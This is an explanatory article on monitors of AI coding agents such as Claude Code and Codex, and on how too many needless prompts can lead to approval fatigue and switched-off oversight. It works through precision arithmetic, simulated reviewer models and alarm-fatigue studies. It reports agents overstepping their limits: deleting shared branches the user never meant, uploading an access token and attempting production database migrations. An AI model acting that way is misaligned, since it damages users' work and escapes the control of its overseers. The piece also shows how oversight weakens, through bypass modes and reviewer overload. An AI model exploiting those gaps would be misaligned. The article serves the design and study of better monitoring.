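# Over-aggressive monitors of AI agents: alert fatigue and disabled oversight

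## What agent monitors do and how excessive flagging can weaken them

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or calling a web service, and using each result to choose the next action. The best-known agents write software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each join a language model to a harness, the program that carries out the agent's actions and applies permission rules to them. A tool call is one action that the agent asks its harness to perform. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a session can run to hundreds of steps, all on the user's machine and with the user's privileges.

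Agents are given a lot of power, so harnesses come with monitors. A monitor is any check that inspects an agent's actions and can allow, flag or block them. Some monitors are fixed rules and some are AI models. Many end in a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve or reject one action before it runs.

Monitors can also flag too much. After approving dozens of harmless prompts, a user may stop reading them or switch them off, so a very strict monitor may protect her less than a laxer one would. This decline in attention to permission prompts as they accumulate is called approval fatigue, and it is the counterpart for AI agents of what researchers who study alarms call alert fatigue.

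### One task, four places for a check

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, clean up old branches and open a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the team's shared code). The agent reads the test and the source file, edits the source file, and runs `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project. It then lists the branches on the shared server, builds a pattern that matches the old ones, and issues a command to delete them. The developer meant only the stale copies on her laptop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar real case of branch deletion, among examples adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour.

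The check that takes the least computing power on such a task is a fixed rule. The harness compares the text of a tool call with a list of patterns, then runs the call, stops it or asks the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. An allow rule is a saved setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. Rules are quick and predictable, but they check the text of a command, not what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the standard objection that a filter blocking the delete command `rm` does not block Python's `os.remove`, which also deletes files.

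An AI classifier can judge actions that the rules don't cover. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides in place of the user whether an action may run. This second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Before the action runs, it does a quick screen that leans towards blocking, then a slower check of whatever the screen flagged. Most reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. A block need not interrupt the user, because the agent receives the reason and can try another way. The harness resumes prompting the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic, auto mode would stop the branch deletion, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

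Codex runs commands inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a reviewer model can decide on requests that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox. Actions that stay inside the sandbox get no extra review.

Users also monitor agents through permission prompts, which show a command and wait for an answer. Even a careful reader may not learn much from the command. Zhong and colleagues note that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

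Other staff can check the agent's work after the fact. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company does this, alongside rules, an automatic reviewer and user approval. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alert about something Codex did, an AI triage agent goes through the Codex logs, including the original request, the tool calls and the approvals. It passes its analysis to the security team, who separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs escalation. Such an alert comes too late to prevent the action. Code review by a colleague also comes too late, and it covers the proposed change rather than the commands behind it, so a reviewer could read every line of the pull request without finding out about the deleted branches.

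### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A monitor either flags an action or lets it through, and the action is either harmless or dangerous. That gives four outcomes.

| | Monitor flags or blocks the action | Monitor lets the action through |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Harmless action | False positive: a prompt before `npm test` | Correct pass: the agent reads a source file |
| Dangerous action | Correct flag: a block on deleting the shared branches | False negative: the shared branches disappear |

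In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 5 are dangerous. The base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous, is 0.5%. The monitor flags 54 calls, 4 of them dangerous and 50 harmless. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks, is 50 in 995, or about 5%. Its false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, is 1 in 5, or 20%. Its precision, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, is 4 in 54, or about 7%.

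The overall catch rate is the share of dangerous actions stopped, after accounting for missed flags, careless approvals and monitors that users have switched off. If a tired user reviewing the 54 flags approves one of the 4 dangerous actions among them, the overall catch rate is 3 in 5, or 60%, even though the monitor's error rates have not changed.

Sorting actions into the two rows takes some judgement, because the same command can belong in either. In auto mode, the classifier lets an agent delete the exact computing jobs it started earlier in the session. It should block the deletion of a job that the agent picked because its name resembled that of the job the user had in mind. The two cases differ in what the user authorised, and users are often vague about that.

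### Three things that users call a false alarm

A prompt appears before `npm test` because a rule covers a whole class of shell commands, not because anything has examined this particular command and found it suspicious. In Manual mode, where the user approves most actions, Claude Code also asks about any command that it cannot fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. It does the same when a command moves into a different directory and runs the version-control program `git` there, since `git` can execute scripts stored in the new directory. When the command is harmless, these prompts are false positives by the definition above, even though the rule has worked as its designer intended.

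In a different kind of failure, the classifier assesses the action but misjudges it, perhaps by treating the company's own storage as external. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about their infrastructure, and that an administrator can supply a list of trusted locations.

Some flags are correct but unwelcome. Suppose a developer in a hurry tells the agent to discard its last attempt, and the harness stops `git reset --hard` because the folder also holds her own uncommitted work. She may be just as irritated as she was by the `npm test` prompt, even though this interruption was worthwhile.

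Each case needs a different response. An allow rule removes the `npm test` prompt, better context helps a mistaken classifier, and the warning about uncommitted work should stay. But an approval log can record all three as "approved", so counting every approved prompt as a false positive will overstate the monitor's errors. Most interruptions in Manual mode aren't classifier mistakes, so a count of those mistakes alone will leave most interruptions out.

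### Why designers lean towards flagging

A deletion that the monitor misses leads to an angry user and a bug report, and possibly a news story that names the product. A needless prompt takes a few seconds of the user's time, not the developer's. Anthropic's incident log includes deleted branches, an engineer's access token that an agent uploaded to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations on a production database. Incident logs don't usually include needless prompts, such as the ninth request to approve `npm test` in one afternoon.

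Agent harnesses also block actions when a reviewer fails to return a usable verdict. Claude Code denies an action under review if the server that should judge it returns no verdict. Codex does not run an action if the reviewer model times out or gives an answer that the harness cannot parse. Each default seems sensible on its own, but users experience their combined effect.

Not every harness leans toward caution. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six harnesses, three (Codex, OpenCode and Cursor) let the agent write anywhere in the project without asking, and Cursor has no default filter on shell commands. Vendors also consider the user's time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI tracks how often Codex asks for review, how much delay the review adds and how often users override it. Still, vendors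 have to look for wasted time themselves, while damage such as a wiped disk gets reported.

### From asking every time to not asking at all

Users who dislike the prompts have plenty of ways out. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Reads | The user approves or rejects each action |
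| `acceptEdits` | Reads, plus file edits and common file commands in the working directory | The user approves or rejects each action |
| `plan` | Reads, plus commands that the classifier approves where auto mode is available | The agent may not edit until the user approves a plan |
| `auto` | Whatever the rules or the classifier allow | The classifier blocks it and the agent looks for another way |
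| `dontAsk` | Read-only actions and whatever allow rules cover | The harness refuses without asking |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | A few prompts and deny rules remain |

Claude Code sessions used to start in Manual mode unless the user chose otherwise. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In current versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. Older records of how people answer prompts therefore come from a period when users got the prompts by default.

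The last row of the table is bypass mode, also known as skip-permissions or YOLO mode, which turns off permission prompts. Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines. Claude Code shows a warning the first time a user starts an interactive session in this mode and, once the user accepts, normally doesn't show it again. Deny rules and rules that explicitly require a prompt still apply. Claude Code also still prompts before the agent deletes something like the home directory, unless the user disables that prompt with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. An employer can forbid bypass mode through managed settings.

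In Codex, the sandbox setting limits what a command can reach, and a separate approval policy determines when the harness prompts the user for approval. OpenAI describes three common policies: with `untrusted`, the harness prompts before any command outside a trusted set; with `on-request`, it prompts when the agent needs to leave the sandbox; and with `never`, it does not prompt. Full access combines `never` with no sandbox, and its command-line shorthand is `--yolo`.

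A permission prompt can let users loosen the check without opening the settings. In Anthropic's example, the prompt for `npm test` has four options: yes, yes without asking again for commands of this kind, yes with a switch to auto mode, and no. The second and third options reduce future prompts. The rule saved in this example is narrow and covers the test command in one repository. A rule that allows everything beginning with `python` is much broader, since a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on.

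### The claim in four links

The argument that over-flagging backfires is really a chain, and evidence can test each link separately:

1. Needless flags interrupt work.
2. Repeated flags reduce attention.
3. Users then add allow rules or enter bypass mode.
4. The overall catch rate ends below that of a less strict monitor.

Trębacz and colleagues say that the friction of approvals leads users to grant full access, set overly broad rules, or approve commands they do not understand. Zhong and colleagues describe a dilemma in which frequent approvals give up the benefit of an autonomous agent, while removing them risks harm. Both groups, like Anthropic, were introducing something meant to reduce the prompts. They may still be right, but this is a reason to check each step between excessive prompts and weaker oversight.

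It is easy to believe that permission prompts interrupt work, especially when a user leaves an agent running and returns an hour later to find it waiting for approval. This is less obvious for a classifier that blocks an action and lets the agent retry, because the block may cause only a short delay that the user never notices.

Reviewers' attention is hard to measure. Habituation is a weaker response to a stimulus caused by repetition, and rubber-stamping is approving requests without examining them. A high approval rate proves neither, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. A better test is to plant dangerous requests and compare how often people catch them early and late in a session. Who gets tired also depends on the monitor. Prompts tire the developer, and after-the-fact alerts tire the security team. Automatic blocks don't need a human reader,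 so they tire no one until the harness falls back to prompting.

Settings records can show that users loosen their checks, but not why. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Some of those users may be tired of the prompts. Others may be running the agent in a disposable container, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable, or may want it to work overnight.

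The claim about the overall catch rate is the strongest of the four, and it could be false even if the other three are true. A strict monitor might annoy its users, lose some of their attention, and lead a few to turn on bypass mode, yet still stop more dangerous actions than a lax monitor that never flagged those actions. A direct test would compare two monitors of different strictness on the same mix of harmless and dangerous actions, with users free to switch either monitor off.

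## Why a stricter monitor can stop fewer dangerous actions in theory

The claim that a stricter monitor can stop fewer dangerous actions than a laxer one is based on simple, fairly old arithmetic. But that arithmetic can't be used to work out how people respond to the extra prompts, so theorists have mostly had to make assumptions about it.

### Most flags are false when danger is rare

Precision, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, depends on three quantities: the base rate (b), the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags (h, for hits) and the false-positive rate (f). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives:

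precision = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all actions that are both dangerous and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged. When b is small, 1 − b is close to 1, so the false-positive rate applies to nearly all of the agent's actions and the hit rate to very few. For example, if one in every 500 actions is dangerous, five out of six flags are false even if the monitor flags every dangerous action and only 1% of the harmless ones.

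*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging what an alarm means. Axelsson imagines a site with a few dozen machines that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even if the software detects every break-in, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 makes a third of its alarms false. Detecting only 70% of break-ins reduces the share of genuine alarms slightly, from 66% to 58%. A higher false-alarm rate reduces it much more. With 100 false alarms a day and at most two genuine ones, about 2% of alarms are genuine.

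Collision warnings in cars have the same problem. As *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains, collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate can go off mostly when no crash is coming.

Axelsson also guessed that low precision would quickly lead a security officer to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, so he drew on research on power stations and other industrial plants. Much of the argument depends on this guess, because an officer who checked all 102 alarms would find both break-ins despite the low precision.

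### From flags to stopped actions

For a monitor whose flags go to a person, the overall catch rate is a product:

overall catch rate = share of use with the monitor on × chance that the monitor flags a dangerous action × chance that the reviewer rejects a flagged dangerous action

Precision does not appear in this formula, so false flags lower the catch rate only if they make reviewers less careful or lead users to turn the monitor off.

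Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 2 are dangerous. A strict monitor flags 99% of dangerous actions and 10% of harmless ones, while a lenient monitor flags 80% and 0.5%. The two could easily be the same classifier with different thresholds. Suppose also that reviewers, who get far more alerts from the strict monitor, reject 30% of the dangerous actions it flags and 90% of those the lenient monitor flags. The 30% and 90% are invented to show how the formula behaves.

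| | Strict monitor | Lenient monitor |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Dangerous actions flagged, out of 2 | 1.98 | 1.6 |
| Harmless actions flagged, out of 998 | 99.8 | 5.0 |
| Total flags | about 102 | about 7 |
| Precision | about 2% | about 24% |
| Review time at 30 seconds a flag | 51 minutes | just over 3 minutes |
| Dangerous flags that the reviewer rejects | 30% | 90% |
| Overall catch rate, everyone's monitor on | about 30% | 72% |
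| Overall catch rate, 40% of users turn the strict monitor off | about 18% | 72% |

(The fractions of an action are averages over many runs.)

The strict monitor flags only 0.38 more dangerous actions than the lenient one but about 95 more harmless ones, so the reviewer reads roughly 250 additional harmless requests for each additional dangerous one. She also gets almost no sign that her attention has slipped, because at 2% precision she would be right 98% of the time even if she approved every request without reading it.

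If everyone keeps the strict monitor on, it falls behind only when the reviewer rejects fewer than about 73% of the dangerous actions it flags (0.72 ÷ 0.99). A drop from 90% to 80% would therefore leave it ahead. But once 40% of users have turned it off, it would fall behind even with a reviewer who never made a mistake, because the overall catch rate would be only 59%.

If a monitor already flags 80% of dangerous actions, a stricter setting can raise its hit rate by at most a quarter, but in this example it increases the number of flags fifteenfold. The argument depends on this difference, so it applies only when the lenient monitor is already fairly good. If the lenient monitor flagged only a third of dangerous actions, its overall catch rate would be about 30%, no better than that of the strict monitor with its exhausted reviewer.

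The table assumes that the 40% who leave the strict monitor switch to no monitor at all, as in bypass mode. If they switched to the lenient monitor instead, the combined catch rate would be about 47%, so their leaving would make things safer. Leaving Claude Code's prompts for auto mode is therefore very different from turning on `--yolo` in Codex. Users who turn a monitor off may also do unusually safe or unusually risky work, so the first term in the formula should strictly be the share of dangerous actions that occur with the monitor on.

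The rejection rate has a similar complication. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed factories, flight decks and control rooms in which an automatic monitor alerts a human one. They showed that the machine and the operator together could perform much better if designers took the operator's workload into account when setting the automatic monitor. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the automatic monitor on its own. In the paper's mathematical model, the machine and the operator also work from noisy and partly overlapping information, so they will tend to miss some of the same things. This probably weakens the case for strict monitoring of agents further, because the dangerous actions that only a strict monitor flags are likely to be subtle, and a reviewer may approve them even when she is not tired.

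A stricter monitor can stop fewer dangerous actions even when the developer isn't tired. If she spends ten minutes on prompts regardless of the monitor, she can give each flag about six seconds with the strict monitor and a minute and a half with the lenient one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that when capacity for human review is fixed, checking every case leaves less scrutiny for each. It cites a comparison in which sending people selected cases raised the share of bad behaviour they detected by about 15% over blanket review, at a false-positive rate of 1%. This was one comparison, on covert misbehaviour at one operating point, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other settings.

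### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

The worked example has only two levels of strictness, and it stipulates a rejection rate for each. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June, replaces those two rates with a curve and asks which level of strictness would let the least danger through. Escalating an action, in Turan's terms, means pausing it for a human decision. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that she catches a dangerous action put in front of her, is:

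r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and C is her capacity, the number she can handle before her reliability starts to fall. The slope s is 0.02, so each request beyond capacity lowers her reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches the minimum, r_min, of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. By the 50th she catches half of the dangerous actions, and by the 65th her rate has fallen to one in five, where it stays.

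Turan applied the formula to 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be difficult. Many were ambiguous, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Others were disguised attacks, or harmless commands that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. Turan labelled 42 safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and treated the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, scored the rest from 0 to 100. Any action at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the others ran.

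The guard then lets some dangerous actions run because their scores are too low, and the reviewer also approves others because she is tired. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second. Turan tried a range of thresholds for reviewers of three capacities.

| Reviewer's capacity | Escalation rate that lets the least danger through | Danger that gets through at that rate | Danger that gets through when the guard escalates everything |
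| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, escalating everything is worse than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. Safety rises and then falls as the escalation rate increases, a pattern Turan calls an inverted U. Turan also ran the calculation with a reviewer who never errs, setting a penalty of 50 points for running an action that should have been blocked and 1 point for a needless request. In that case, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. Both calculations used the same actions and the same guard, so the recommended policy depends heavily on what one assumes about the reviewer.

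Turan acknowledges that no people took part. The reviewer is simulated and assumed to get worse with every request beyond capacity, and the inverted U follows directly from that assumption. The labels are also one author's judgements. When three AI personas labelled the same actions, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. The percentages in the table would presumably differ with either persona's labels.

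The mix of actions limits the result more than the small sample does. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions are dangerous, a base rate of 66%, against 0.2% in the worked example above. Even when the guard escalates everything, two-thirds of the requests are justified, so the simulated reviewer tires mainly from reviewing correct flags. The model therefore poorly represents a developer who spends an afternoon approving harmless commands such as `npm test`. The high base rate also helps explain why the best escalation rates are so high. At 64%, the reviewer handles 80 requests, far beyond a capacity of 10 or 25, because the guard distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones too poorly to let more of them run without review. To miss no dangerous actions, it had to escalate nearly every safe one too.

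Turan's reviewer and Axelsson's security officer fail for different reasons. The reviewer tires as the number of requests grows, whether or not they are false. The officer stops trusting the alarms because most are false, even if there are only a few. Dropping correct but minor warnings helps if the problem is volume, but makes things worse if the problem is low precision. In that case, the vendor should remove only the false warnings. The worked example can't separate the two explanations, since the strict monitor has both more flags and lower precision.

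A developer who runs several agents at once has to handle all of their requests, so she sooner reaches any limit on how many she can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this failure oversight saturation and warns that it can set in long before any particular mistake gets through. Attackers may also try to overload reviewers, a threat that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes in its discussion of approval fatigue.

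### Earlier work on experts who tire

The idea of a reviewer whose workload makes her less reliable comes from research on learning to defer, and Turan claims no credit for it. In learning to defer, a system learns to decide, case by case, whether an AI model or a human expert should answer. Most of that research treats the expert's accuracy as fixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption with a method called FALCON.

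The simulated expert's accuracy rises to a peak as she warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor as she tires. In one set of experiments, on sorting everyday photographs into 100 categories, accuracy starts at 70–90%, peaks at 80–100% and ends at 40–50%. Only cases sent to the expert add to her workload, by one unit each, so sending her an easy case now makes her less useful for a hard one later. FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to send, given the case, the expert's workload so far and a limit on the share of cases she may receive.

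Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume the expert's performance stays constant. They scored each method by its average accuracy as the AI's share of the cases ranged from none to all. When the methods were trained on the same fatigue pattern used in the test, FALCON beat the best rival by 0.8 points with an expert who stayed accurate throughout, by 3.8 points under normal fatigue and by 5.0 points under rapid fatigue. When the expert tired, dividing the cases between human and AI beat giving them all to either one, a result that resembles Turan's inverted U. Dividing the cases brought no improvement when the expert stayed accurate.

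These experts were also simulated. In one test, Zhang and colleagues made the experts' performance decline as it did in a study of mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive films. FALCON still outperformed the alternatives, but this decline is much smaller than Turan's, from 100% to 20% within 40 requests. FALCON also has an AI answer for every case the human doesn't see, whereas in Turan's set-up an action that skips the reviewer runs anyway.

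The other method that Turan builds on, DeCCaF, limits workload without modelling fatigue. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* for bank-fraud teams, where a missed fraud costs far more than a false alarm and each analyst has a limited caseload. One model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, within each analyst's limit. In tests on nine synthetic analysts, DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The analysts' error rates depend on the case but not on how many cases they have already seen, so the method can keep to a workload limit but gives no basis for choosing one.

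The fraud experiments also show the base-rate problem. About 1% of all applications were fraudulent, and analysts saw only those that an alert model had flagged. When Alves and colleagues raised the alert model's false-positive rate from 5% to 15%, the fraudulent share of the analysts' cases fell from roughly 11% to 6%.

The system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and sends her fewer cases when her accuracy seems to be falling, so it doesn't need an assumed fatigue curve. This suits real people better than assuming a steady decline, because a radiologist may tire over the morning and recover after lunch. Feedback on accuracy would be hard to get in an agent harness. The harness can record that a user approved a command, but usually nobody checks later whether she should have.

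### When the argument fails

The argument against strictness depends on a person reviewing the monitor's flags, and in Claude Code's auto mode there usually isn't one. Without a reviewer who could tire, the strict monitor in the worked example would stop 99% of dangerous actions and the lenient one 80%. The strict monitor would also block about 100 harmless actions in every 1,000, which would slow work and cause some tasks to fail. Users could still respond by turning it off, but it would stop more dangerous actions than the lenient monitor until they had it off about 19% of the time.

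Alert fatigue can still matter when a classifier makes most of the decisions, because auto mode resumes prompting the user after twenty blocks. A monitor as strict as the one in the example would reach that limit in about 200 actions, while the lenient monitor would block only seven actions in 1,000.

The argument also fails if attention holds up. If reviewers reject 90% of dangerous flags under either load, the strict monitor catches 89% and the lenient one 72%, provided nobody turns either monitor off. Experiments, rather than theory, have to establish whether attention falls and how fast. Much also depends on how quickly the flags arrive. If the 1,000 actions are a single day's work, 102 flags would overload a reviewer with Turan's capacity of 25. Spread over a five-day week, they come to about 20 a day, and if she recovers overnight, as Zhang and colleagues assume, she never tires. Their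 warm-up phase also suggests a risk with the lenient monitor. In the photograph experiments, the expert needed between 5 and 20 cases to reach her best, so a reviewer who gets seven flags might still be out of practice when the dangerous one arrives.

Sorting flags by severity could also make the strict monitor more effective than the lenient one. Suppose its risk scores put the lenient monitor's seven flags at the top of the list, and the reviewer reads those with 90% reliability and skims the other 95 with 30%. She would then stop about 78% of dangerous actions, slightly more than with the lenient monitor alone. The low-ranked flags do no harm if they don't take attention away from the high-ranked ones. But the risk scores must separate the serious cases from the rest, which the guard in Turan's tests could not do reliably. The reviewer must also be able to see the flags together. A security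 team that reviews alerts after the fact can start with the most serious, but a developer gets permission prompts one at a time, while the agent waits, and can't know whether a more serious one is coming.

Reviewers could also wait to act until several signals agree. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes similar waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting makes sense for a suspected intruder who may stay logged in for hours, but it helps much less with a delete command, which does its damage as soon as it runs.

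## Studies of alarms and warnings before AI agents

Researchers studied how people react to false alarms long before coding agents existed. Their subjects included nurses in intensive care, doctors, security analysts, people browsing the web, and students watching gauges. In nearly all of these studies, a fixed rule or threshold raised the alarm and a person had to respond. The results therefore apply best to permission prompts, less well to AI classifiers that block actions on their own, and not to code review.

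### Answering alarms and trusting silence

People can respond to an alarm system in two ways, and false alarms may affect both. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. A developer who stops to examine a permission prompt is complying with it. If she never looks at the actions that ran without a prompt, she is relying on the monitor. In principle, a false alarm should reduce only compliance, because it gives her a reason to doubt the next alarm but not to doubt silence, and a missed danger should reduce only reliance.

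Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when its value left a safe range. The gauge showed a failure in half of the trials. One group had no help. The others had an automatic aid that alerted them when it detected a failure. Depending on the group, the aid was perfect, prone to false alarms (it caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms) or prone to misses (it caught only 8 of the 40).

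| Automatic aid | True alarms that participants accepted | Average response time after a true alarm |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Perfect | 96% | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 0.37 seconds |

Students whose aid gave false alarms still accepted nearly all of the true ones, but they took four times as long, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms. Overall, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid. Their joystick work also suffered, even while the aid was silent, so false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, while misses reduced only reliance. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms damage trust in the whole system more than misses do, because people notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss.

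This supports part of the claim about over-flagging. False alarms slowed people down and made their judgements worse, but didn't lead them to ignore true alarms. However, the conditions were favourable, since more than half of the alarms were true, compared with about 2% for the strict monitor in the worked example, and participants saw on screen after every trial whether they had been right. The fall in reliance might even help with an agent. A developer who no longer assumes that all is well when the monitor raises no alarm may look more closely at what the agent does between prompts, which takes time but could reveal something the monitor missed.

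Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. For example, someone who expects a quarter of alarms to be true responds to about a quarter of all alarms. The other 10% responded to either all of the alarms or none.

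If reviewers of agent actions behaved like this and chose flags to examine at random, they would examine 2% of the strict monitor's flags and 24% of the lenient monitor's. Even if they never misjudged a flag they examined, the overall catch rate would be about 2% with the strict monitor and 19% with the lenient one, both very poor. The assumption of random choice is probably too pessimistic where people can check an alarm easily, as the students with the gauge could. Those students accepted true alarms far more often than false ones.

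### Attention over days and weeks

To test whether attention recovers between sessions, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues ran a five-day experiment, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They showed participants computer security warnings while recording their eye movements and measuring their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Attention to the warnings declined over the week. It recovered at least partly from one day to the next, but not enough to make up for the decline. Zhang and colleagues' simulated experts start each day fresh, so they are probably more resilient than real people.

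When people's brains respond less to a repeated warning, it does not necessarily mean that they are being careless, because someone who already knows what a warning says doesn't need to read it again. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a large drop in visual processing after only the second exposure, when hardly anyone could be tired (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*).

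The second experiment by Vance and colleagues is better evidence because it recorded what people did. For three weeks, participants installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings substantially less often over time. Among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for example with a red background or a small jiggle, adherence fell more slowly and was still high at the end. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the BYU Marriott School of Business at the researchers' university, reports that people heeded the changing warnings "20 percent more of the time".

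Permission prompts for agents already vary in the command they show, but the dialog and buttons stay the same, so people may not notice that the text has changed. In an online experiment that Vance and colleagues review, participants saw a dialog many times in quick succession before its content changed, and only 14% recognised the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who recognised a change to a third. This is about the closest the older research comes to the situation of a developer who approves `npm test` all afternoon and then gets a prompt for something else.

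Doctors' behaviour fits this pattern less well. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether responses declined over time for six reminders newly added to the patient-record system of a network of health centres near New York. If people become desensitised to an alert, they should accept it most often when it is new. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of the six, a flu-vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

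Six reminders are not many, and these clinicians were already getting thousands of alerts a year. Reminders about a new subject would have looked much like the old ones, so any habituation may have happened before the study began. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial with the opposite result, in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

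### Too many alerts, or too many useless ones

Some of the best counts of false alarms come from hospitals. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients for 31 days. The monitors produced 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 alarms for serious heart-rhythm disturbances with all the recorded heart traces and, where available, blood pressure, and judged 88.8% of these alarms to be false.

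That figure needs some care, because one patient with unusually weak heart signals produced 45% of the alarms the researchers examined. The share of alarms that were false also varied, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and deadly rhythm, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. Just as a nurse would be wrong to distrust both alarms equally, a developer would be wrong to treat all permission prompts alike. Many of the true alarms were not useful either. After the researchers excluded a patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically, 93% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, were for episodes too short to need treatment.

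Drew and colleagues counted false alarms but did not measure how staff responded, so their study does not show fatigue. Ancker and colleagues analysed how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug-safety alerts between 2010 and mid-2013, but did not measure whether the alerts were right. Clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit accepted reminders at a rate about 30% lower. The rate was 10% lower for each additional five percentage points of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The numbers of patients and visits made no difference to the rate.

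These results apply to reminders about things like vaccines and screening, though they are often cited as figures for drug alerts. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so that rate had almost no room to fall. The study also compared different clinicians, rather than the same clinician on different days. Clinicians with more complicated patients got more reminders, and they may have had better reasons to decline them. Differences between clinicians can easily mislead. In the same data, clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, but this is not good evidence that drug alerts improve attention.

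Repeated alerts are relevant because permission prompts are so repetitive. After overriding an alert once, clinicians overrode later copies for the same patient 88% of the time for reminders and 99.9% of the time for drug alerts. They may have been rubber-stamping, but the first decision could equally have been sensible and still applied. A doctor who has already considered an interaction between two drugs doesn't need to reconsider it at every renewal.

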